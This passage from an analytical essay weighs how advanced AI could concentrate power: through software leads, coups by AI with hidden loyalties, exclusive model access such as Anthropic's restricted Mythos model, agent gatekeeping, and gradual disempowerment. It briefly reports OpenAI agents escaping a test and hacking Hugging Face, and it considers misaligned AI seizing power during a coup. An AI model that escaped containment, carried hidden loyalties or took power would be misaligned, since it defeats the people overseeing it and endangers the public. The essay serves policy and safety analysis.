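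Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, which makes a sudden halt soon less likely. This is much weaker evidence about the conditions that would matter most for dominance, in which AI has fully replaced the researchers and software is doubling every few weeks. Chan and colleagues think AI's contribution hasn't yet reached the level that would set off an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

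### From better software to world domination

A company with software 64 times better than a rival's could run 64 times as many AI workers on the same chips. To gain a decisive strategic advantage and dominate the world, it would still have to turn their work into something others couldn't resist, and do so before its rivals caught up.

Much of that requires production. Chan and colleagues accept that even AI that is better than people at everything might not greatly accelerate technology, because running experiments, obtaining specialised materials and getting regulatory approval all take time. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a greater acceleration. They argue that the world's research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the total cognitive work AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. They think a century's worth of technological progress could happen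 in a decade once AI's contribution rivals that of people. They expect mathematics and computer science to speed up much more than drug development or particle physics, which need slow or expensive experiments.

Most weapons are on the slow side of that divide. Cyberattacks are the main exception, because a developer can write and use them without building a factory, and Chan and colleagues suggest that a state could turn a modest lead in cyber operations into a decisive one. But disabling a country's power grid doesn't give the attacker control of that country's territory, and a nuclear-armed country might retaliate. An AI company has no territory or army of its own, and governments control the land its data centres stand on. A decisive strategic advantage therefore seems more plausible for a powerful state, or for a company with a state behind it, than for a company alone.

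Even a powerful state may not be able to turn a monopoly on a new weapon into domination. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't come to dominate the world. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century happening ten times as fast, with only three months between the start of the Manhattan Project and the bombing of Hiroshima. At that speed, the American monopoly would have lasted about five months. A fast-moving leader might have a much greater advantage than the United States did, but its officials would have very little time to decide how to use it. AI could help them plan, but moving an army would still take time.

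Rivals could also narrow the lead through theft. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model's parameters too. Stolen parameters could close a software gap of months almost overnight. But China has only about a seventh as much AI compute as the United States to run the model on, so theft would greatly reduce the American lead without ending it.

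A rival that couldn't copy or steal the technology might attack before the leader became too powerful to stop. Chan and colleagues warn that if one state seemed likely to gain a decisive military lead, others could threaten or take preemptive action. This risk gives the leader a reason to hide its progress, which is easier when developers use their best systems internally before releasing them.

Leaders can also lose time through their own accidents. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused one important kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. If software were doubling every month, a complete two-week halt would let competitors gain on the leader by a factor of about 1.4.

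### Could a temporary lead become permanent?

A developer that expected others to catch up could try to use its temporary lead in software to gain an advantage that would outlast it. MacAskill and Moorhouse include takeover by the people who control superintelligence among the risks, and reject the view that everything depends on whether AI obeys. They want governments to prevent concentrations of power that would be hard to reverse, for instance by ensuring that several democratic countries have data centres and parts of the chip supply chain.

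They stress that some of these measures will work only if people start on them before an intelligence explosion. For example, several developers or countries that all think they might lose a race have good reason to sign an agreement to share power, but the winner has much less reason to sign one afterwards.

A developer's lead could last even after competitors copy its software, if that software has already been used to build far more factories than they have. MacAskill and Moorhouse think very rapid technological progress would probably cause an industrial explosion as well. Suppose a country that produces 5 percent of the world's output uses robots to double its output every year, while output elsewhere grows by 3 percent a year. Within five years it would produce more than the rest of the world combined, without attacking anyone.

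This example assumes that the country can get enough land, energy and materials, and that others keep selling to it as it overtakes them, though they might well stop. Today's leading developers are especially vulnerable to being cut off, because one Taiwanese company makes nearly all their advanced processors and competitors own much of the compute they use.

The example also assumes that nobody else learns to do the same. If a second country of the same size began the same doubling a year later, the leader would stay only about twice as large, which is far from enough to dominate the world. To make its lead permanent, the leader would have to prevent the second country from starting, perhaps by buying up the chip supply or by sabotage. Rapid growth could make either easier, but both would also give everyone else a reason to unite against the leader while they still could.

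## How could control of AI become control over other people?

A company or government with a long lead in AI would still need other people to obey it, and until now, making people obey has required many willing helpers. In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist German official, seized the government quarter of Berlin with several thousand soldiers and declared himself chancellor. He gave up after four days in which civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank wouldn't give him money, and millions of workers went on strike.

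Executives depend on other people too. 80,000 Hours points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. Any of them could resign, talk to a journalist or do the work badly on purpose. This has often failed to stop leaders, since plenty of people obey terrible orders out of fear or for pay. But leaders still have to keep many people on their side, and they would no longer need to if AI could do those people's work.

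### Seizing power without human supporters

*AI-enabled coups*, an April 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that sufficiently advanced AI would allow a very small group, perhaps even one person, to seize power, including in established democracies. Military coups still happen occasionally, but 80,000 Hours notes that they almost never happen in mature democracies.

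Most directly, a leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. If a president today ordered the army to arrest the supreme court, the order would pass through generals, colonels and soldiers, any of whom could refuse. An automated force that put the president's orders above the law would carry it out. Such loyalty needn't be secret, and many people might mistake it for an ordinary chain of command. The machines wouldn't have to replace the whole army. 80,000 Hours mentions historical coups in which a few battalions took power by persuading other forces not to intervene.

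A developer could also build AI with a hidden loyalty, so that it appears to behave as its users intend while secretly serving a particular person or group. Plotters ordinarily have to recruit officers one at a time and risk exposure with each approach, whereas every copy of such a model would have the same loyalty, in whatever office or military unit ran it. If the model helped to build later models, it might pass the loyalty on to them, including ones the army bought years later. An AI company's leaders are in the best position to build in a hidden loyalty, though a foreign government or a rogue employee with enough access might also try.

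Senior people in a company or government might instead keep the strongest AI for themselves. Davidson and his co-authors worry most about superhuman ability in weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. In an ordinary coup, the plotters and the government's defenders have advisers of roughly equal quality. With exclusive access, the plotters could have millions of expert AI advisers. The plotters could use these advisers to break into an army's automated weapons, for example, and disable them or take them over. This is less certain to work than commanding a loyal army, because the group would have to build up its power before anyone noticed and stopped it.

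| Route | What the plotters no longer need | Who could most easily try it | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that obeys only a leader | Soldiers and officials who will follow unlawful orders | Heads of state and military commanders | Rules that make government AI obey the law |
| AI with a hidden loyalty | Fellow conspirators inside the army or government | Leaders of an AI company | Independent audits, internal security, several suppliers |
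| Exclusive access to the strongest AI | A large staff of human experts | Senior people in an AI company or government | Sharing access with other institutions |

Davidson and his co-authors want developers to write rules that forbid their models from helping with a coup, and to make those rules hard for insiders to get around. They also want auditors to check models for hidden loyalties, and governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. 80,000 Hours also suggests protecting whistleblowers and giving legislatures and auditors access to capabilities that aren't safe to release widely.

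Buying from several suppliers looks like an especially robust safeguard, because it can work even if the auditors miss something. If three companies each supplied a third of an automated force, a corrupt company would still face the other two-thirds. But the companies would have to develop their systems independently. If all three had used the same older model to help build their systems, and that model had a hidden loyalty, the new systems might all have inherited it.

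Some of the other safeguards depend on the people they would restrain. A president who controls the military's AI may be able to change the rules it follows. 80,000 Hours warns that stronger government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for executives to stage a coup but easier for officials.

Even a successful coup in a powerful country wouldn't prove the concentration claim, which is about power over everyone. 80,000 Hours accepts that a group that seized one institution might still be far from making all the important decisions about the future. A coup in the United States would still bring a group much closer to that, because the country contains most of the world's AI compute.

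### What a developer knows before anyone else

Developers train and test a model before they release it, so they know what it can do before anyone else does. This head start gives them little power if they release the model a few weeks later. But if the model can do something dangerous that no other model can, its developer may hold it back for longer, and can then decide who else gets to use it.

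Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a case of this. On 7 April 2026, the company announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview that it didn't plan to make generally available. In a few weeks, the model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had hit five million times without catching it. Mythos Preview also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn ordinary access to a machine into complete control. It found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance.

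Anthropic had a good safety reason to restrict Mythos Preview. Attackers can use a software flaw as soon as they find it, but defenders need time to write a repair and install it everywhere. Releasing the model to everyone at once would have given attackers an advantage until the repairs were ready. Anthropic therefore gave it first to eleven large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use. The independent software developer Simon Willison accepted the case for the restriction in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

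The restriction also gave Anthropic a lot of discretion. For a time, the company knew of serious flaws in the world's most widely used software that its makers didn't know about. Anthropic reported flaws so that the makers could fix them. A company with worse intentions, or an employee who stole the list of flaws, could have used them to break into other people's computers, and outsiders would have had little warning.

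Anthropic also chose who could use the model to defend themselves. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* promises the partners' defenders "a head start". A bank outside the group didn't get one, although it would have benefited when the partners repaired software that everyone uses. Several of the partners, including Amazon, Google and Broadcom, also supply Anthropic with compute. A huge number of people depend on these companies' systems, so almost anyone would have included them, and their selection isn't evidence of favouritism. But outsiders have to trust Anthropic's judgement about which others to include.

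Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the project's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, most of which provide critical infrastructure. It estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but with about 200 partners, the project would reach at most one in a thousand of them.

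Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. If so, its exclusive position would be brief, and the restriction would mainly allow time for repairs. But someone who needs to break into a system only once could do so within that time.

Anthropic has since moved towards giving different users different versions of a model. Claude Fable 5.1, which went on general sale in September, is the same model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5.1, according to mythos.one's unofficial guide, *How to Use Claude Mythos*. Fable refuses high-risk requests about cybersecurity and the life sciences or passes them to another model, while Mythos is less strict with vetted users. In October Anthropic introduced three tiers of access for security professionals. Many more people can therefore use its strongest model, but the company still decides what the model will do for each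 of them.

Anthropic has suggested that, in the medium term, it might be ideal for an independent body to run such large security projects. That could mean no single company chooses the partners, but it wouldn't help with a model that nobody outside the company knew about.

### Power over customers

Even without secrets, a developer has power over people who rely on its models because it sets the price and terms of use and can close a customer's account. Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* objects in particular to developers that compete with their own customers. For example, a start-up might use Anthropic's models to run a coding tool that competes with Anthropic's Claude Code. Anthropic could then decide how the start-up may use its models, or "pull the plug at will".

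Investors appear to take this kind of competition seriously. In February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Cowork, with plug-ins for industries such as sales and finance. Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, reports that the release set off a trillion-dollar fall in software shares, as investors speculated that the technology could make many software businesses obsolete.

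So far, most customers who dislike a developer's terms can go elsewhere, as Anthropic's recent price cuts suggest. They would have less choice if one developer's models became much better than the rest, because switching would then mean accepting much worse work. Switching also gets harder over time. A hospital that has built its records, scheduling and staff training around one company's AI can't replace it quickly, even if competitors offer equally good systems.

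Controlling access to Mythos Preview gave Anthropic more of this kind of power than an ordinary product would. Once their free credits ran out, partners were to pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, and at first they couldn't buy anything comparable elsewhere. The guide from mythos.one lists much lower prices for the later public model, $10 and $50. Even a company with no equal competitor may have to lower its prices to attract many customers, but it can choose when.

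### AI agents as gatekeepers

Personal agents could make ordinary people dependent on AI companies too. Colville (2026) reports in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have released consumer agents since mid-2026. He thinks each company wants its agent to become the main way people shop, book holidays, read news and deal with the government. His article presents the findings of *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, a November 2026 report by the Open Markets Institute, a think tank that campaigns against monopolies.

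A company whose agent did most people's shopping could charge sellers high commissions. Suppose a shop makes $30 on a $100 sale before overheads. If it can reach a customer only through the agent, it may accept a $20 commission, because making $10 is better than losing the sale. The company could also favour sellers that pay for better placement, and use the agent's detailed data on each user to help sellers charge people as much as they are willing to pay.

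An agent could steer what people do without changing their minds. In an eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot that secretly argued about basic income had hardly any effect on users' opinions. But people who ask an agent to order the week's groceries often let it choose the shop. If it always picks a shop that pays the agent's owner, they may never find out that another was cheaper. An agent that chooses which news stories to summarise falls between these two cases, because it can leave stories out, but users can still hear about them from friends or on television.

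Colville worries most about markets where people can't easily change agents. He counts 29 Google products, including Gmail, Maps and Android, that connect to Google's assistant, and 18 Microsoft products that connect to Microsoft's. A new company could build a better agent and still struggle to compete if Google's agent worked more smoothly with people's email, calendar and phone.

However, agents also give new companies a major opportunity to challenge today's dominant platforms, according to *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025). If a person's agent can search every shop, they no longer need to start at Amazon. But the paper predicts that the first successful agents will come from companies that are already platforms or want to become them, so the likely result is a similar market with different companies in charge. It therefore argues for agents that act for their users instead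 of for a platform.

The Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, by Sally Hubbard, would accept an alternative in which people at least know when an agent works for a company. That seems like much weaker protection. Shoppers know that supermarkets arrange shelves to sell more, but they still buy what is at eye level.

Colville also fears that companies could use their control over essential services to coerce people politically, though he gives no example of an AI company doing so. A company that openly cut off a politician's supporters would lose customers and probably end up in court. Less visible pressure seems more likely, such as making a critic's business slightly harder for AI agents to find.

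### How different kinds of power could combine

Hadshar's 80,000 Hours profile of extreme power concentration describes how wealth, public confusion and seizures of power could strengthen one another. People who seize a government or a leading company can use it to get rich and control information. Wealth buys political influence, which makes a seizure of power easier. And if most people can't tell what is happening, they can't act together to stop others from seizing power or amassing wealth. Experts whom 80,000 Hours consulted disagreed about which of the three was most important.

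Public confusion is the least studied of the three, and it can happen without anyone intending it. AI may advance so quickly that only people with the best systems can follow events. Companies may keep their work secret for good reasons, such as security, and still leave the public uninformed. Training could make AI advisers favour the company that made them if nobody checks for this bias. A company could also add to the confusion deliberately, for example by using AI to lobby every member of Congress individually, with offers of money and expert help for their next campaign.

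But these forces could reinforce one another and still level off. Suppose a company gains 10 units of influence and uses them to gain another 5, then 2.5, and so on, so that its influence never rises above 20 units. If each gain instead brought a larger one, its influence would grow until someone stopped it. Nobody has measured which pattern AI companies follow more closely. Great wealth can also turn people against a company, as it did with Standard Oil, which the US Supreme Court ordered to be broken up in 1911.

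80,000 Hours thinks extreme power concentration would be hard to reverse. Dictators eventually die, but AI systems could keep enforcing their wishes indefinitely. If one group ruled the whole world, it would also have no foreign enemies. Few past regimes have had either advantage, so the fact that they all ended is less reassuring than it might seem.

### Would a plot succeed?

People who plan an illegal seizure of power have to keep it secret. If each person who knows about a plot independently has a 2 percent chance of revealing it, a plot with 100 members has a 13 percent chance of staying secret, while one with five members has a 90 percent chance. So the danger depends heavily on how many people a plot would need.

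In 2026, secretly training a frontier model to help with a coup would probably take quite a few people, because many people work on such a model and some of them might notice odd training data or test results. The plotters would also need an army or government that relied on the model enough for the coup to work. Both obstacles could shrink as AI takes over more of the work. AI already writes most of the code at Anthropic, and an engineer who only approves code in bulk is less likely to spot something strange than one who wrote it.

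Another objection is that nearly everyone would lose from a coup, including most of the people who have power now. Judges, generals, billionaires and the heads of competing AI companies have strong reasons to resist, and they have money, lawyers and AI of their own. Their self-interest is a stronger reason for hope than trust in executives' good character. However, they would have to notice the plot in time and believe that others would resist too. Someone who expects the plotters to win may make a deal with them instead. 80,000 Hours also warns that people who expect others to seize power may try to do it first.

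AI might refuse to help. But in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei worries that an automated drone army would obey unlawful orders that professional soldiers would be more likely to question. He wants autonomous weapons to respond to court orders and legislation instead of blindly following commands, and suggests that judges or a legal review panel could have an off switch. If these safeguards worked reliably, an automated army might be harder to misuse than a human one, since fear and bribes wouldn't affect it.

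A model's refusals protect people only as long as nobody can remove them. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos show that a company can offer the same model with stricter or looser safeguards. Refusals that come from the model's training are harder to change than a filter around the model, but people who control the parameters and enough compute can retrain the model to remove them. Refusals therefore protect less against the people who run the company than against outsiders and ordinary employees. Davidson and his co-authors propose strong internal security partly for this reason.

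Having AI models refuse unlawful orders can also conflict with preventing an AI takeover. Such a model has to judge what is lawful, and during a coup both sides usually claim to be the legal government. If the model judges wrongly, or pursues aims of its own, its ability to disobey becomes dangerous. Amodei's proposal reduces this problem by giving the final decision to courts and other legitimate authorities, though plotters might try to take control of them or imitate them.

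A would-be dictator would also have to worry about disloyal AI. A comment on the LessWrong page for *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who used AI to seize power would make it very easy for misaligned AI to take power itself. The plotter would have to trust the AI with the whole operation and would have few people to supervise it. That should discourage a cautious plotter, but people who attempt coups aren't usually cautious. If one went ahead, the world would face the risk of both a human coup and an AI takeover.

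### What Amodei and other experts expect

Amodei has been unusually direct about the danger from companies like his own. *The Adolescence of Technology*, which he published in January 2026, discusses AI companies as a risk immediately after authoritarian governments. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as saying that such companies have large data centres, the greatest expertise in using frontier models, and in some cases daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users. He wrote that they could use their products to "brainwash their massive consumer user base" and that their governance "deserves a lot of scrutiny".

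A month later he told the podcaster Nikhil Kamath that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power was concentrating in the industry, "almost overnight, almost by accident". He said this was partly chance, because there is "a certain randomness" in who ends up leading companies that grow so fast. Angelo also reports that Amodei and his six co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. The donations wouldn't affect who controls Anthropic's models.

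In his later essay, Amodei compares the danger to the East India Company and the American Gilded Age, both examples of companies capturing governments or acting like them. He worries that soon it won't be safe to fully entrust AI to either companies or governments, and he wants checks on both. For companies, he points to regulation and structures such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission.

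His proposed regulation covers little of this danger. Outside experts would test models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block a model only on those grounds. The tests wouldn't necessarily look for a hidden loyalty to the developer's own executives. The scope is narrow because a government that could block models for any reason might use that power against its critics. But this leaves the company largely responsible for restraining its own leaders.

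Amodei says that warning about these risks isn't in Anthropic's commercial interest. Some warnings may help the company by making its products sound powerful, but telling customers that AI companies might brainwash them seems less likely to help.

People who don't run AI companies also worry that AI could centralize power. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to assess 24 risks from AI for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts gave "power centralization" an average severity of 3.47 out of 5, almost the same as the highest score, 3.49. They also chose the three risks that concerned them most, and 23.5 percent included power centralization. Only the risk of weapons and cyberattacks was chosen more often,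 by 26.8 percent.

They also put the chance of catastrophic harm from power centralisation by 2030 at 18 percent if governments and companies carried on as usual (95 percent confidence interval 12.1 to 24.8 percent). With practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk, their estimate fell to 11 percent. With the same efforts, their estimate for competitive dynamics, the risk that an AI race leads developers to release unsafe systems, fell from 16.6 to 7 percent. One expert called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits.

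The 18 percent figure covers more than the chance of a coup. Saeri and colleagues defined the risk to include an unfair distribution of AI's benefits and greater inequality. Catastrophic harm could mean something like a global collapse of democracy, or it could mean more than a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses. Software shares lost about ten times that amount after the release of Claude Cowork. An expert could therefore give a fairly high probability while thinking that a small group is very unlikely to gain lasting power over everyone else by 2030.

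## Could people lose influence without anyone seizing it?

People could lose power even if nobody plots against them and every AI system does what its owner asks. Employers and governments listen to people partly because they need them, and AI could end that need. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose nearly all their influence this way, one sensible decision at a time, and never get it back.

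### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, cultures and states give people roughly what they want, although nothing guarantees this. People steer these systems partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think people may have more influence, though less visibly, because none of these systems has ever been able to run without them.

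Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US output, so companies mostly produce things that people want. Consumers have money to spend mainly because employers pay them. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given rulers a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even harmful ideologies have been limited, because a movement that ruins its followers eventually runs out of people to spread it.

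Companies, governments and ideologies depend on people, and AI could gradually remove that dependence. If a company replaces its accountants with AI and cuts its prices, competitors that keep theirs may lose business. Students who see this coming won't train as accountants, so a few years later even a firm that prefers human accountants may struggle to find any. A government that collects most of its revenue from AI companies gains less by educating children, and one with automated police has less to fear from a strike or a protest. An ideology that AI systems spread among themselves could survive no matter how much it harmed people.

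Losing influence in one area can then cause people to lose it in another. Companies that grow rich by automating can lobby for laws that allow more automation, which makes them richer still. Voters might ask the state to protect their incomes, but the state would depend on them less than before.

### Richer but less influential

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may live as well as before, or better, but have less and less say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet even basic needs.

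Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and workers receive half of them. AI then raises output tenfold, to 1,000 units, while labour's share falls from 50 to 10 percent. Workers' total pay doubles, from 50 units to 100, so they can buy twice as much as before. But the income of the people who own the machines rises from 50 units to 900. The owners used to have as much to spend as the workers, and now they have nine times as much to spend on investments, newspapers and political campaigns.

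A relative loss can become an absolute one if both groups need something that AI can't make more of, such as land. If land prices rose tenfold, in line with output, a family that used to spend a fifth of its income on the land under its home would need all of its income to pay for the same plot, even after that income had doubled. Prices probably wouldn't rise that much everywhere, since people can move or live in taller buildings, and AI would make many other things cheaper. But Kulveit and colleagues think many people could be unable to afford land or energy even if entertainment were abundant.

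Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate work and share it more widely, but their cultures have little influence within the states around them. Kulveit and colleagues would consider a future like that for everyone an enormous loss, because people could no longer direct most of the world's resources towards things they valued, though someone who cares mainly about living standards might accept it.

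### Countries that live on oil

Some governments already get much of their money without needing their citizens to earn it. Political scientists call them rentier states, and most rely on oil. Drago and Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that AI would put governments and large companies everywhere in a similar position. The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in natural resources to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. A government funded by oil gets little financial return from good schools, and one funded by taxes on AI companies might get even less.

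Oil doesn't determine how a government treats people, though. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, also compares AI with oil. Its claim that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty goes too far, given Oman's record.

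The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, attribute the difference to rulers' fear of revolt. They argue that credible threats led most Gulf monarchies, especially Oman, to build welfare states. Drago and Laine doubt that such threats would work against a government with advanced AI, which could spot a revolt early and put it down with drones.

Norway got rich from oil without becoming less democratic or neglecting its people. Its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen. When it found oil, Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had capable, mostly honest officials, working courts and an active press. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but fairly strong democracies did not. This is encouraging for today's democracies, which would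 face the changes AI brings with their institutions already in place. Drago and Laine are less encouraged, because few countries are as well governed as Norway was.

Norway is also an incomplete test, because oil provides only about 30 percent of the state's revenue and Norwegians still staff its ministries and army. Even Saudi Arabia, at about 75 percent, needs people to run the country and has a reason to develop other industries before oil demand declines. Drago and Laine expect AI's curse to be stronger because AI won't run out and could also do the officials' work. They may be right, but no oil state has been able to do without people, so the comparison can't show how a government would act if it didn't need them.

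### Has it started?

If AI were already making workers less necessary, their share of income should be falling, and in the United States it is. Labor's share was 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). On a different measure, pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 is on track to be the first year below half since 1929 (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026).

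But most of the decline came too early for AI to explain it. On the Bureau's measure, labour received 66.2 percent at the end of 1960, according to Phillips (2026) in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, and still 63.9 percent at the start of 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* (2026). The share has mostly stayed between 54 and 57 percent since 2010, so most of the 11-point fall since 2000 happened long before anyone used a chatbot at work. GDN Online attributes the long decline to weaker unions and factories moving abroad, with automation, and possibly AI, adding to it more recently. The economist Gregory Daco thinks even the recent productivity gains predate AI, Roytburg (2026) reports in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*.

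The argument starts from the claim by Kulveit and colleagues that labour's share of US output has been remarkably stable, at around 60 percent for over a century. They use a different measure from the official series, which looks much less stable. Americans have kept their votes and legal rights through the 11-point fall in the official series, so a moderately lower share doesn't seem to be enough to disempower people.

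AI could also reduce labour's share without replacing anyone. In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, Krugman (2026) argues that data centres are absorbing investment that would otherwise have built houses and factories, and that they employ very few people relative to the amount invested. He expects slower wage growth rather than mass unemployment. Epoch AI found that investment in computing infrastructure had doubled to 1.4 percent of US output by early 2026, which makes an effect on wages plausible. But if Krugman is right, part of the pressure on wages may ease when the building boom ends, whether or not AI can do people's jobs by then.

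Studies of young workers look more directly at replacement, because companies can stop hiring beginners without firing anyone. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the US jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. In France, *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI (Head Topics, November 2026). Employers may well be hiring fewer beginners because of AI, but there is little sign yet that they need fewer people overall.

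Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes of all kinds supplied 11.5 percent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022. They would say the curse had begun once company taxes mattered as much as oil does in Norway or Saudi Arabia. AI is far from that point, because the leading developers' revenue is still tiny compared with the world economy.

### People would still have rights

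A person who loses a job keeps the right to vote, own property and go to court. Kulveit and colleagues accept that these rights might survive on paper, but they expect politicians to rely increasingly on AI to tell them which laws to pass, to write the laws and to explain what existing ones mean. Elections would then affect less of what governments do. A state that didn't need its citizens' taxes or labour would also lose less by taking their rights away.

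Trammell and Patel (2025) think full automation would probably make inequality grow without end unless governments redistributed a great deal, because income would come from owning capital and most people own little. *Dos Capital*, a reply to their essay, says even this picture assumes that humans would remain the main owners of capital, make sensible decisions about it while AI outthought them, and live in a world that respected their property claims indefinitely. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's point that England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

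The disagreement is about whether rights can outlast the bargaining power that helped people win them. There is some evidence that they can. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, observe that essentially every developed country makes large payments to people whose labour employers don't value highly, especially the elderly. But most of that money comes from workers, who expect to grow old themselves. Nobody knows whether a small group of owners would keep paying for everyone else on the same terms. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* takes a middle position, suggesting that existing democracies might continue for a while out of habit, and that in a rich enough world even a little redistribution could let the poor live very well.

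### AI could help citizens too

Someone who can't afford a lawyer or a lobbyist might soon have an AI version of both. The AI could read a 900-page bill overnight, explain how it would affect their rent, and find thousands of others with the same complaint. Kulveit and colleagues' proposals include similar AI delegates that would faithfully represent people's interests and keep up with faster-moving institutions.

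They don't think it would be enough, because making it easier for people to influence governments doesn't protect people's beliefs from AI-driven changes in culture. A delegate also can't supply bargaining power that its user lacks. A good lawyer can get a worker a better contract if the employer wants to hire that worker, but not if the employer has no use for them. So AI advisers would help a great deal if ordinary people mainly lack information and organisation, as they often do now, but much less if nobody needed anything they could withhold.

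AI might eventually help large groups of people cooperate so well that competition no longer dictated their choices. But Drago and Laine expect AI to replace workers before the technology or the institutions that would use it are ready to support such cooperation.

### Slow change leaves time to respond

A gradual loss of influence should be easier to stop than a coup, since people have years to notice it. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which used its money for decades to influence governments and public attitudes, as an example of economic power spreading into politics and culture. Yet many governments eventually taxed and restricted cigarettes.

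Kulveit and colleagues reply that people may not notice the danger while the economy is growing and services are improving, and that noticing it may not help. A country that limited AI to protect its workers could fall behind countries that didn't, and a company that kept people in charge could lose customers to one that didn't. By contrast, restricting cigarettes put no country at a military disadvantage. The argument therefore depends on whether the main competitors could agree to hold back together, or whether one could hold back alone without falling too far behind.

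Earlier recoveries may also be a poor guide. Irwin and colleagues note that real wages in Britain stagnated between about 1790 and 1830, while output per worker rose rapidly. Workers eventually found jobs in the new factories, but the wait was long, and the factories needed their labor. If AI could do the new jobs too, more time wouldn't by itself restore workers' bargaining power.

### Sharing the income or the machines

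Governments could try to replace lost wages with payments from AI's earnings, but they would first have to collect the money. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) describe two stages. In the first, taxes on labour income lose their importance and governments rely on consumption taxes instead. In the second, AI also uses most of what the economy produces, so governments have to tax capital.

Irwin and colleagues propose a "token tax" for the first stage. At a 10 percent rate, an AI company would owe the government 10 cents for every $1 it billed a customer for AI output. The country where people used the AI would get the money, so countries without their own AI companies would benefit too. Cloud companies would check the token counts, though models that people run on their own machines remain an unsolved problem. The tax would cover only final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment. A firm that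 replaced its accountants with AI might therefore pay nothing, even though the tax is meant to stop the tax system from favouring machines over workers.

Any such tax could also make the government depend on AI companies for revenue, as an oil state depends on its wells. Kulveit and colleagues warn that when the state hands out AI's wealth, citizens become dependent on the state instead of the other way round. That is why it matters how much control people get over the machines as well as how much money they receive. Trammell and Ho arrange the main proposals in that order, from least control to most:

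| Proposal | What people would get | What they would depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners | The owners' continued agreement to give |
| Universal basic income | Regular cash from the government | A state that keeps taxing the owners and paying everyone else |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends or services from shares the state owns | A state that manages the shares for its citizens |
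| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | Courts and companies that respect small shareholders |
| Basic capital with "kill switches" | Shares, plus a device that can shut down some equipment | A switch that works and that nobody can disable |

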